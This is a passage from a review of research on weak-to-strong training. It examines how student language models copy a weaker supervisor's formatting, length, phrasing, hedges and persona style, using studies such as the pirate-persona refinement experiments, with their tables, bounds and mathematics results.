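DPO instead risks exaggerating any formatting difference between the preferred and rejected texts. One of the paper's pairs from real weak models is about when humans first settled the world. The preferred response, from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, has a numbered list with bold headings, while the rejected one, from a model half the size, is a plain paragraph. Geng and colleagues found no difference that held across all the pairs they read. But if the larger model used lists more often overall, DPO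 could teach the student to use them more than either model did.

### Length

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also reports average response lengths for several small models on the same set of about 265,000 prompts. Within each family, smaller models wrote longer responses. Qwen 2.5 averaged 1,318 tokens at 0.5 billion parameters, 777 at 1.5 billion and 709 at 3 billion. Llama 3.2 averaged 1,041 tokens at 1 billion parameters and 779 at 3 billion. The preferred responses in Tülu 3's own data, which came from a pool of much stronger models, averaged 444 tokens.

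Geng and colleagues think part of the excess length comes from faulty outputs, because very small models sometimes repeat the same tokens until they reach the length limit. A weak supervisor's texts may therefore be long both because its style is wordy and because it sometimes fails to stop. A developer could filter out the repetitive texts, but the rest would still be wordy.

The evidence on whether students copy length is clearer for stronger teachers. *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Do, Pham and colleagues, 2026) trained two students on 922 worked solutions to questions about long documents. The solutions had a median length of 1,480 tokens. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned from the larger Qwen3.5-35B, and GPT-OSS-20B learned from the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

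Both students wrote longer outputs after training. The increase was especially large for GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, which makes it think less before answering. The Qwen student's distribution of output lengths came to resemble its teacher's, which Do and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned the teacher's way of reasoning. They report the lengths only in a chart, which shows the direction of the change more clearly than its size.

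The extra length was partly useful. Average accuracy rose by 6.25 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B at low effort and by 3.37 points for the Qwen student. One test question asked in which year measles cases were highest worldwide. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B relied on a sentence about a rise in 2019 and gave that year. After training, it listed the totals for six years and correctly chose 1980. In this case the student had copied a habit of checking, which made its answer longer. But length did not make answers good in general, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a commercial model used for comparison, had the shortest outputs and the highest average accuracy.

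When the team multiplied the learning rate by ten, the trained models wrote such long outputs that many test requests timed out. SFT pushed length well past its level in the training texts, as it did with the 24.6 bold sections. A high learning rate could explain both cases, but Geng and colleagues do not report the rate they used for the nine-section student.

An older study offers a cleaner comparison of lengths. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned base models, which have had only pretraining, on different selections from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses from an OpenAI model. One selection contained the 1,000 longest responses and another the 1,000 that GPT-3.5-Turbo rated highest. They also used LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that its creators took mostly from online forums or wrote themselves. None of these sources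 was a weak supervisor for the models in the experiment. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the trained models had these average response lengths:

| Training set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all 52,000 responses | 586 | 556 | 450 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 highest-rated | 745 | 540 | 502 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest | 1,810 | 1,104 | 937 |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 1,097 | 1,197 |

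Training on the longest responses made outputs roughly two to three times as long as training on all of Alpaca did. The smaller number of examples can't explain this, because training on the 1,000 highest-rated responses led to much shorter outputs. Length also depends on the student model, as Llama-2-7B wrote almost twice as much as Mistral-7B after training on the same texts.

Output length is also far from proportional to the length of the training responses. LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as the longest 1,000 in Alpaca, but in the team's own tests, Llama-2-7B wrote outputs of similar length after training on either set. If one weak supervisor writes twice as much as another, its student would not necessarily write twice as much as the other's.

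Zhao and colleagues found that one model trained on an edited version of the longest responses wrote steadily shorter replies after an early stage of training, which seems to contradict the copying of length. Over the same period, an LLM judge preferred its replies to a reference model's more and more often. The team concludes that the model was learning a more refined structure as well as how to write at length.

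The shortening is still compatible with imitation. A base model has had little training in ending a reply, so it may ramble at first and then learn from the examples where to stop. Its replies would then get shorter, approaching the length of the examples. A strong student that is already a chat model would start with a settled reply length, so imitating its supervisor could make its replies longer or shorter.

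A student that has learned to write at length may keep doing so even when told to be brief. Zhao and colleagues tried to control the length of their models' replies with prompts, such as one asking for an answer "in as few words as possible". This worked with Mistral-7B, but none of the prompts they tried worked with Llama-2-7B.

With DPO, length depends on which response in each pair the labels favour. Geng and colleagues compared two ways of labelling responses from small models. The first always preferred the larger model's response, and the second used GPT-4o to choose. The student trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote about 200 characters more per answer. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o favoured longer responses and that the student learned this preference. Under the first method, the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the labels did not generally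 encourage longer answers.

### Borrowed words and phrases

Wording is harder to separate from content than headings or length are. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, distinguish two kinds of copying. In tone imitation, the student uses words from its training responses, including ordinary content words as well as words that set a tone. In style imitation, it copies broader traits, such as writing long, detailed and well-organised answers.

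Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and other base models on several public datasets, including Alpaca and LIMA, so the demonstrations came from human writers and an OpenAI model stronger than the students. To find the tokens that training had changed, they used the base model to rank each token of the fine-tuned model's response, as in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They call a token "shifted" if the base model ranks it below third and "marginal" if it ranks second or third.

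The results depended on how much of the model the training could change. LoRA, which makes small updates, mainly changed the first 5% of each sentence. After that, the model continued much as the base model would have. The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic words, such as "typically", or sentence openers, such as "However". Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, changed words of every kind throughout the sentence.

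About 81% of words that began with a shifted token appeared somewhere in the training set, compared with 67% of words that began with a marginal token. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as borrowing, but it is weak evidence by itself because a set of 52,000 responses contains most common English words, so many matches would occur by chance. The percentage for words that training left unchanged would be a useful comparison.

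Their evidence on whole phrases is stronger, because long matches are less likely to be accidental. Four experts marked the false or unhelpful phrases in the students' responses. On average, about 72% of these phrases also appeared in the training set, where the experts often found them in an example about an analogous idea.

When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 gave a false answer that drew partly on two unrelated training examples, one about the longest basketball tournament and the other about the smallest atom. All three questions ask for an extreme of size or length, and the model seems to have reused words from such questions. The base model had the correct knowledge, according to the researchers, and models trained with LoRA on the same kind of data answered correctly.

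The experts judged that 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully fine-tuned models came from a particular training example in this way. For LoRA, the share was 13.9% of 500. The judgments involve some interpretation, because a keyword from the false answer appeared in its supposed source only 61.6% of the time. But if the experts had been finding connections everywhere, the two methods probably wouldn't differ so much.

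Copying a phrase goes beyond surface style when the phrase contains a false claim. If a strong student borrows "metals tend to lose heat fast" from its weak supervisor's answer about spoons, it copies both a style of explanation and an error. LoRA might reduce such borrowing, but it is unlikely to keep out the supervisor's stock openings, because openings are the part of the text that LoRA changed most in these experiments.

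Style imitation can also lead to false claims when a student writes long answers without enough knowledge to fill them. After full fine-tuning on LIMA's long responses, Llama-2-7B often began with correct information and then invented details. Another copy of the model, trained on versions of the responses that GPT-4 had shortened, made up fewer facts and scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, though its answers had less depth. When the first model had good knowledge of the subject, human evaluators preferred its longer answer.

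A strong student with a weak supervisor is better off than Llama-2-7B was, because it may know enough to fill the extra space with correct details. If it copies a wordy supervisor, it might pad its answers more than it invents facts. It would be most likely to invent facts on topics where the supervisor wrote at length and the student knew little.

Weak supervisors may also give the student a narrower range of phrases to learn. In data from Geng and colleagues, the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters used 6.6 million distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens, the 1.5-billion model used 5.1 million, and the 0.5-billion model used 4.6 million, even though its texts were by far the longest. No student in that comparison learned from the texts by SFT, so the data don't show whether a student would pick up the narrower range.

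### ChatGPT's style in weaker models

In 2023 many developers tried the reverse of weak-to-strong training by fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's responses, hoping to match its abilities cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested how much these models learned, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The main training set combined about 50,000 conversations that people had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

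About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Comparisons by GPT-4 showed the same trends. On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the students did no better than the base models, and some did worse. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more training data from ChatGPT did not.

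One pair of answers shows how the raters could be misled. The question asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT gives an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary, and most of the content is correct. The student's answer has the same three parts and is worded just as confidently, but its list of differences is entirely wrong. For instance, it describes standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, although standard REINFORCE has no critic.

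Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the crowd workers favoured confident, well-organised answers and missed errors that took expertise or time to find. The researchers had already removed programming questions because crowd workers could not review them reliably, but the same was evidently true of many of the remaining questions.

The students could learn facts when the training data focused on them. The team used ChatGPT to produce another 6,000 questions and answers modeled on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about Wikipedia topics. A student trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on the test. This fits the argument from the training loss, because ChatGPT's layout appeared in every conversation in the main dataset, while any one fact might have appeared once or never.

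The students may also have lost less knowledge than their falling scores suggest. Gudibande and colleagues attribute some of the decline to a mismatch between conversational training data and the format of the tests, so part of it could be a change in how the students answered. Zhao and colleagues later found that such declines are avoidable. Their Llama-2-7B model trained on 1,000 edited long responses averaged 56.4% on tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 53.1% for the base model.

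For weak-to-strong training, the study is good evidence that a model can learn another model's style without gaining its knowledge. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT looked more capable than they were, while a strong student that copied a weak supervisor could look less capable than it is. If the supervisor wrote polished answers with many errors, raters might not notice a change in the student's style. They would then have to check the content to find out whether the student had also picked up the errors.

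### Hedges and refusals

The evidence on hedging is indirect. In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, the word "typically" became more likely after LoRA training. That word often weakens a claim, so fine-tuning can teach this kind of wording, but the result doesn't show how often the students hedged overall. Gudibande and colleagues provide a clearer example of the opposite effect, in which imitation models took on ChatGPT's confident manner without the knowledge to justify it. If a student can learn unjustified confidence from a stronger teacher, it could presumably learn unjustified doubt from a weaker one.

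Copying a weak supervisor's rate of hedging would matter more than copying an unnecessary list, because readers use hedges to decide how far to trust a claim. Suppose the supervisor is sure of its answer on 40% of questions and hedges on 10% of those, but hedges on 90% of the questions where it is unsure. Its overall rate is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 58%. A student that learned only this rate would hedge on 58% of questions whether or not it knew the answer. Even if it was right 90% of the time, it would needlessly hedge 58% of its correct answers and leave 42% of its wrong ones unhedged.

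A student could also learn which questions its supervisor found difficult and hedge on those, including many it could answer easily. In both cases the hedges would reflect the supervisor's uncertainty instead of the student's. Counting hedging words wouldn't reveal the problem, since a student with well-justified hedges might use just as many. The researcher would have to compare how often the student hedged when it was right and when it was wrong.

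Refusals are easier to measure, and here there is a test with weaker teachers, although it used DPO instead of SFT. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 to prefer one small model's responses over those of a smaller model. They then measured how often it refused unsafe requests and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Before this training, the student scored 96.2 for refusals and 90.1 for resistance to jailbreaks. Higher is better on both:

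| Preferred model, rejected model | Refusals: preferred, rejected | Refusals: student afterwards | Jailbreaks: preferred, rejected | Jailbreaks: student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Llama 1B | 85.6, 74.7 | 96.5 | 80.5, 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Qwen 0.5B | 82.1, 71.7 | 96.1 | 71.1, 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B, Qwen 1.5B | 87.4, 82.1 | 96.3 | 57.6, 71.1 | 74.7 |

The student's refusal score hardly changed, even though every model that supplied preferred responses scored at least eight points lower than it did. Unlike the SFT students in the experiment with bold headings, it did not move towards its teachers. There is no sign of a large extrapolation either, but the student's score was already so close to 100 that it had little room to improve. The training prompts may also have contained few unsafe requests and so taught it little about refusing them.

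Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all three cases. It fell most in the last, where the preferred model was easier to jailbreak than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student learned to be less resistant from this difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell by about eight points with the Llama pair, whose preferred model was the more resistant. The researchers suspect the prompts, which came from Tülu 3's preference data. When they trained the student on the original responses to those prompts, which much stronger models had written, its resistance fell to 79.1.

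## Experiments that score style and content separately

Few of the studies of length, layout and phrasing checked how the copying affected the content of the same answers. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues did so in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024). They had smaller, weaker models answer questions as pirates, fine-tuned larger models on the answers, and scored each of the larger models' replies separately for content and for how well it imitated a pirate. A pirate voice doesn't make a claim true or false, so a larger model could in principle learn the voice and keep all of its knowledge. The team revised the study for a conference under a new title, *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (2025).

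### Pirate answers from weak models

The weak supervisors were Falcon-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B and a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers told each one to answer as a pirate, and also told Llama and Falcon to stay in character even if they didn't know the answer. The training questions were the first 100 in Dolly, a public collection of instructions and responses. The strong students were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Neither received instructions about pirates in training or testing, so they could learn the voice only from the weak supervisors' answers.

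One question asks who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. Falcon's answer was in the right style, with a greeting to its "hearties" and a wink between asterisks at the end, but it named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

The simplest way to use such answers is naive fine-tuning, which means SFT on the weak answers as they are. This changed the content of the student's answers as well as their voice. Before training, GPT-3.5-Turbo responded to a request for words that rhyme with "instruct" by listing "conduct", "construct", "destruct" and others. After training on Falcon's answers, it greeted its "hearties", said it would instruct the user to come up with some rhymes, winked and stopped. The reply made no false claims but didn't include any rhymes. The student may have learned from short, theatrical demonstrations that a greeting and a wink were a sufficient answer.

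GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 10 for content and, separately, for style. The content rating covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The style rating covered how well the reply captured the pirate persona. Each score was the average of ten ratings at temperature 1. The test questions came from shortened, 100-question versions of AlpacaEval 2.0, which has general requests, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that people often answer with a common misconception.

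A student trained on Falcon's answers said that porcupines attack by shooting their quills, and then pretended to fire some at the user. Porcupines can't shoot their quills. The judge gave the reply 3.15 for content and 8.25 for style.

Somerstep and colleagues report the overall results for naive fine-tuning in charts without printed values. Students fine-tuned on a hundred short answers from a much weaker supervisor had substantially lower content scores than the student without fine-tuning, and their scores fell further when the supervisor's answers were worse.

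### Biographies with planted errors

A side experiment with biographies has exact scores for the students before and after training. It used 52 occupations dominated by men, such as engineer and physicist. An OpenAI model wrote a short biography of a famous woman in each occupation, then rewrote it with factual errors but kept her name. One rewrite described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a French botanist who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

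The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each student on the corrupted biographies and another on versions the student had first improved itself. The students then wrote new biographies of the same 52 women, and GPT-4o graded their accuracy from 0 to 10. The students also wrote a story about a person in each occupation, and the researchers counted how many of the stories had a woman as the main character.

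| Student | Training texts | Accuracy | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 8.97 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Corrupted | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Improved by the student | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Corrupted | 6.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Improved by the student | 8.77 | 98% |

Every training text was about a woman, and both students learned this pattern completely. Both also became less accurate, GPT-3.5-Turbo by 1.2 points and GPT-4o-mini by about 2. When the students improved the texts before training, the share of stories about women stayed almost as high and accuracy did not fall.

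This experiment only imitates a weak supervisor, because a capable model planted the errors on purpose. The accuracy test also asked about the women in the training texts, so the students may have just repeated errors from those texts. In one printed answer, a fine-tuned student described Judith Love Cohen, an aerospace engineer, as a computer scientist who had advanced artificial intelligence and robotics. That claim was in neither the original text nor the corrupted one, which made her a marine biologist. If that student was trained on the corrupted texts (the paper doesn't include this detail), its answer suggests that it learned to invent achievements as well as to repeat false ones.

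### One setting for style and errors

Somerstep and colleagues explain the loss of content with a simplified picture of a language model, in which the model is a mixture of concepts. A concept is a way of responding, such as the manner of an ordinary assistant or that of a pirate. Given a question x, the model in effect picks a concept k and answers in that manner:

p(answer | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) × p(answer | x, k)

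Before training, the student has the same second factor as an ideal, knowledgeable pirate, because their knowledge is the same. They differ only in how much weight they give each concept. The weak supervisor has the right concept but a corrupted second factor, so it answers in a pirate's voice but gets facts wrong. Good training would change the student's concept weights and leave its knowledge intact. But the student is trained only on finished answers, which combine the pirate's voice with the supervisor's mistakes.

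To prove something about this, the researchers replace texts with numbers. Each concept becomes a vector βₖ, and the answer to question x is βₖᵀx plus some noise. In the version used in their proof, naive fine-tuning looks for the vector β that minimises

Σᵢ (βᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)² + η ‖β − β_start‖²

Here yᵢ is the weak answer to question i, and β_start is the weighted average of the student's concepts before training. The first part rewards agreement with the weak answers. The second part shrinks the student back towards its starting point, more strongly for a larger η. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, but stopping after a few passes through the data, or updating only some of the weights, has a similar effect. On average, the solution is a blend:

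γ β_weak + (1 − γ) β_start, where γ = 1 / (1 + η)

The researchers' Proposition 3.2 then gives a lower bound for the student's squared error:

error ≥ γ² A + (1 − γ)² B + γ(1 − γ)(1 − α)(1 − ρ)

A is the squared distance between the weak supervisor and the ideal pirate, and B is the squared distance between the untouched student and the ideal pirate. The weight that the untouched student gives to the pirate concept is α. The last quantity, ρ, is the inner product of the supervisor's vector with the ideal pirate's, and it is 1 for a supervisor without errors. (Expanding the square gives twice the last term. The term can't be negative, so the bound holds, but the true error is somewhat higher.)

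As an invented example of how the bound behaves, suppose the student has two concepts and starts with a weight of 0.9 on the ordinary assistant and 0.1 on the pirate. All the vectors have length 1, the two concepts are at right angles, and ρ is 0.8. The supervisor's vector is then 0.8 times the ideal pirate vector plus 0.6 times a pure error vector, which gives A = 0.4 and B = 1.62.

| Shrinkage | η | γ | Old style remaining | Error copied | Lower bound |
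|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Light | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Heavy | 9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 1.33 |

Without shrinkage, the student drops its old style and copies all of its supervisor's error. With heavy shrinkage, it copies almost no error but still sounds like an ordinary assistant. Light shrinkage helps a little, but no setting gets the bound much below 0.35. A larger training set doesn't help, because the remaining error is in the average of the weak answers. The new style and the supervisor's mistakes reach the student through the same vector, so γ scales them together.

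Random mistakes are less of a problem in this theory. If the student can only reweight the concepts it already has, and the weak answers are correct on average, the appendix's bound on the student's error shrinks as the number of examples grows. This agrees with the label experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which students filtered out random flips but kept systematic errors.

In the simplified regression model, a student can't learn a greeting faster than a false claim. With real text, the SFT loss on long texts favours whatever recurs most regularly, so a student that stopped training early might learn more of the pirate's voice for a given amount of error than the table implies. But the rhyming answer suggests that if a supervisor regularly fails to complete its tasks, that failure is as easy to learn as the greeting.

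### Letting the strong model rewrite the answers

If the strong student already has a pirate concept, the weak answers only need to tell it which concept to use. Somerstep and colleagues propose a method called refinement, which uses the weak answers as examples in a prompt and gets the training texts from the strong model:

1. The weak supervisor answers all the training questions as a pirate.
2. For each question, the researchers build a prompt from five other questions with their weak answers, followed by the question itself.
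3. The untouched strong model answers the question. It has seen how the supervisor writes, but not what the supervisor wrote about this question.
4. The researchers fine-tune the strong model on its own new answers, without the examples.

In the third step, the model relies on in-context learning, which means it picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. GPT-3.5-Turbo's refined answer about Billy the Kid keeps the greeting to "hearties" and the closing wink but names Paul Newman.

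The theory treats in-context learning as inferring which concept produced the examples. The invented student from earlier gives the ordinary assistant nine times as much weight as the pirate. If each weak answer is 20 times as probable from a pirate as from the ordinary assistant, the odds in favour of the pirate are 20 to 9 (69%) after one example and 400 to 9 (98%) after two. The student then answers using its own version of the pirate concept, so the supervisor's mistakes affect the result only if they make the concept harder to recognise.

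Somerstep and colleagues prove that the remaining weight on wrong concepts falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. For a supervisor with systematic errors, the rate depends on the square of ρ. If ρ drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the prompt needs four times as many examples for the same certainty. They assume that the strong model already has the right concept and that the examples are independent.

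A second version of refinement, infer-and-respond, passes even less of the weak text to the student. The strong model reads some weak answers, describes their style in one sentence, and then answers the questions with only that sentence as a guide. The researchers tested both versions on a task with a more practical style, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat and other weak models explained scientific topics by analogy. The judge rated accuracy and the use of analogies from 0 to 10. The researchers report that refinement again taught the style without reducing accuracy, though they present these results in charts too.

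Their example from this task is about the principle of least action in physics. Llama opened by praising the question and compared a physical system to a river running down a mountain. Its answer had five sentences, although it had been told to write fewer than five. The strong model summarised the style as friendly and engaging, with relatable examples and metaphors. Its own answer was about finding the quickest route through a crowded city. It had eight sentences and didn't praise the question, because neither the length nor the opening was in the summary. A one-sentence description could therefore filter out many surface features, including ones the researcher would want to keep.

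The new explanation is clearer, but it still wrongly treats action as a kind of effort or energy. The strong model wrote this one without access to Llama's answer, so the mistake was probably its own. Refinement can't produce training texts that are better than the strong model's knowledge allows.

The biography experiment used a third version, ask-to-improve, in which the strong model reads the weak answer to a question and corrects it. This lets errors through more easily. In the improved text about Judith Love Cohen, the student restored her career as an aerospace engineer but kept an invented story about an evacuation system that saved the crew of an Arctic ship. The researchers avoided infer-and-respond here because the corrupted texts consistently misdescribed women's achievements. When they asked the strong model to infer the values behind the texts, it picked up harmful ones because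 it couldn't tell which of the supervisor's consistent features the researchers wanted.

### The same pirate with different knowledge

Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two methods based on the work of Burns and colleagues. In the first, bootstrapping, a weak model trains a middle-sized one, which then trains the strongest. Here, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned from the weak answers and GPT-4o-mini learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The second, which they call data doubling, replaces the confidence loss used by Burns and colleagues, because OpenAI doesn't let customers change the training loss. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini two answers to each training question, one from the weak supervisor and one of its own.

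These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on TruthfulQA, with content first and style second:

| Weak supervisor | Refinement | Bootstrapping | Data doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33, 7.99 | 3.79, 8.42 | 7.92, 2.38 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07, 7.70 | 5.29, 8.47 | 6.45, 5.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07, 7.85 | 3.12, 7.87 | 7.18, 3.57 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.58, 5.70 | 2.88, 4.49 | 6.14, 3.57 |
| Average | 7.26, 7.31 | 3.77, 7.31 | 6.92, 3.79 |

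The average scores, which the paper does not report, show that refined and bootstrapped students imitated a pirate equally well, but the refined students' content scores were almost twice as high. With Mistral as the supervisor, the style scores differed by only 0.02 points and the content scores by nearly 4. Sounding like a pirate therefore can't explain most of the loss of content after bootstrapping.

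The AlpacaEval results are harder to interpret because the students differed in both content and style. With Llama as the supervisor, the bootstrapped student scored 6.14 for content and 8.65 for style, while the refined student scored 8.08 and 6.71. The bootstrapped student's stronger pirate style could explain part of its lower content score. Refinement transferred the voice less well on AlpacaEval with all four supervisors. The Dolly questions printed in the paper are mostly short requests for facts, much like those in TruthfulQA, so the students may not have fully learned to use the voice for other kinds of request.

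Data doubling mostly kept the student's knowledge and its ordinary voice. The researchers compare it to stronger shrinkage in their bound, which predicts this trade-off. Llama's student wrote like a pirate in roughly one answer out of five, even though half of its training answers were in pirate style. This estimate assumes that an ordinary answer scores 1 for style and a pirate's scores 8.4; the student averaged 2.38. The student's own answers were already probable before training, and a short training run may not have been long enough to make pirate answers equally probable. Gemma's student, with a style score of 5.65, was much closer to an even split, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

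None of the methods transferred Falcon's style well to GPT-4o-mini. Its demonstrations may have been less consistent in their use of the persona.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examines the incomplete transfer of style. It proves, for a broader class of mixture models, that refinement leaves some weight on the wrong concepts whenever the number of examples in the prompt is fixed. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the weight vanishes only as the number of examples grows. In a new persona test with GPT-4o-mini, refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, while naive fine-tuning reduced accuracy.

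The follow-up also tests a procedure that doesn't train on weak text or use it as examples. The researchers sample answers from the strong model, sort them into clusters, find the cluster closest to the weak answers and fine-tune the strong model on that cluster. The strong model learned the persona and kept its accuracy. The procedure requires that the strong model already produce the wanted style some of the time, which the researchers assume. They describe the test as a toy setting and the general procedure as impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

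### The judge and the choice of style

One prompt asked GPT-4o for both scores, so its rating of one could have influenced its rating of the other. The pirate voice might have raised or lowered the content score, for example. Averaging ten ratings reduces random variation but doesn't remove this kind of bias. The bias is unlikely to affect the comparison between refinement and bootstrapping much, since the pirate voice was equally strong in both. It is more likely to affect comparisons with the untouched student, which doesn't talk like a pirate.

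The content rating also included depth and level of detail, which depend partly on length, while the style rating covered only the persona. If a student copied its supervisor's habit of answering in one short sentence, the judge would probably lower the content score and leave the style score unchanged, which would look like a loss of knowledge. The rhyming answer fits this description, since GPT-3.5-Turbo had surely not forgotten the word "conduct" after training on 100 pirate answers. The experiment therefore separates content from persona but not from other surface features, such as length. Counting the words in each student's answers would have helped, as would asking the students to complete the same tasks at a set length.

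The weak answers may also have been worse than necessary. The small model had to stay in character even when it couldn't answer the question, which may have led it to make up answers. In its ordinary voice, it might have replied that it didn't know. Some of the damage to the students could therefore come from this instruction. A useful control would be pirate answers that the student had written itself on request.

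The researchers wanted the strong model to copy the style, which is the most important limit on what their experiment shows about unwanted copying. They chose a voice that any strong model can recognise from a few lines, and they counted its transfer as a success. In-context refinement could work against someone who wants a student to avoid its supervisor's padding, lists and hedges. In the example about Billy the Kid, the refined answer repeated the supervisor's greeting and wink. If the weak answers were full of numbered lists, the strong model would probably write lists too, but with correct items. Refinement therefore suits researchers who want to remove the supervisor's errors and keep its style.

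Ordinary habits might also be harder to infer than a persona. An ordinary assistant is very unlikely to answer like a pirate, so a few examples are enough to infer the persona. A slightly wordy or cautious answer could easily come from an assistant with or without that habit, so the strong model would need many more examples to adopt it. This could keep the strong model from copying some unwanted features, but the persona tests provide no evidence on this.

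### Mathematics and the untouched student

In the persona tests, the weak supervisors taught only a style. Somerstep and colleagues chose a third task in which the supervisor was meant to improve the content. The weak models (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) first trained on correct solutions, then wrote their own for problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on either these solutions or refined versions of them. Each refinement prompt included three examples for GSM8K and two for MATH. GPT-4o scored each solution from the fine-tuned models 1 if both the reasoning and the final answer matched the answer key, and 0 otherwise.

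Naive fine-tuning did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo on either set with any of the three supervisors, and it often made the model substantially worse. Training on refined solutions raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy above its starting level. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement did better than naive fine-tuning, but the gains were limited. A stronger model probably has less to learn from solutions it wrote itself, guided by a few weak examples.

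Whether such a result counts as a success depends on the baseline. PGR, the measure that Burns and colleagues used, takes the weak supervisor as its baseline. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the same model without weak supervision. A student can do well by the first standard and fail the second. Suppose a weak supervisor solves 40% of the problems, the student solves 70% before any of this training, and a student trained on correct solutions solves 80%. If the student solves 60% after training on weak solutions, its PGR is 50%, even though it solves fewer problems than it did before.

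The stricter test suits demonstrations well, because a strong chat model can already answer most of the questions in its own way. If training on weak text lowers its score by ten points, the developer would have been better off not training it, unless the text taught the model something else of value. In the pirate task, the text taught the persona. The weak supervisors had no better facts to offer, so the untouched student's content score is close to the best one could hope for there. A reasonable standard is therefore a clear gain in style with no loss of content. Naive fine-tuning failed this standard on content. Refinement roughly met it, with content scores close to or above the untouched student's.

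In the follow-up, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K solutions from a stronger teacher, GPT-4o. It did better than when fine-tuned on refined solutions, so refinement left room for improvement. However, a stronger teacher isn't available to a developer whose strongest model is the student.

The mathematics scores can't show which features of the weak solutions harmed the strong student's performance. A small model's solution can contain wrong steps, but it can also skip steps, order them differently or leave out checks that the strong student would normally make. The judge's single mark combines all these effects. The judge may even have penalised some correct solutions, since the grading instructions required reasoning that matched the key, and a student can reach the right answer by another route.

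## Reasoning in another model's style

In the mathematics tests of Somerstep and colleagues, a strong student could have lost accuracy because the weak solutions contained wrong steps or because they were written in an unfamiliar style. A study posted on an online forum in May 2026 better separates these causes. The researchers fine-tuned models on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests, then tested them on mathematics, which those answers rarely involved. Some students did much worse than before fine-tuning.

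The researchers call this off-model SFT because a model other than the student wrote the training text. Text the student wrote itself is on-model. They tentatively conclude that the student adopts the other model's reasoning style and reasons poorly in it. They use "reasoning style" to mean a model's habits when it works on a problem: its phrases, the order of its steps, how it breaks the problem up, what it checks and what notation it uses.

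Qwen models, for example, normally write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and often use it in chat replies too. After training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely uses LaTeX in chat, they stopped using it. The strong student copied the smaller model's formatting even on problems unlike those in the training texts.

### Losses on problems that need long reasoning

The students included three Qwen models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each student trained with LoRA on one teacher's answers to the Alpaca prompts, then took four tests of 200 problems each:

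| Test | What it requires | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a script can check | Scores mostly held |
| MMLU | Choosing an answer to a knowledge question, in one token | Scores mostly held |
| MATH-500 | Working through mathematics problems | Some students fell sharply |
| Olympiads | Working through olympiad problems | Some students fell sharply |

Within MATH-500, the students' scores fell more on the harder problems, so the damage seemed to affect long chains of reasoning more than knowledge. Removing Alpaca's few simple mathematics examples from the training data made no difference.

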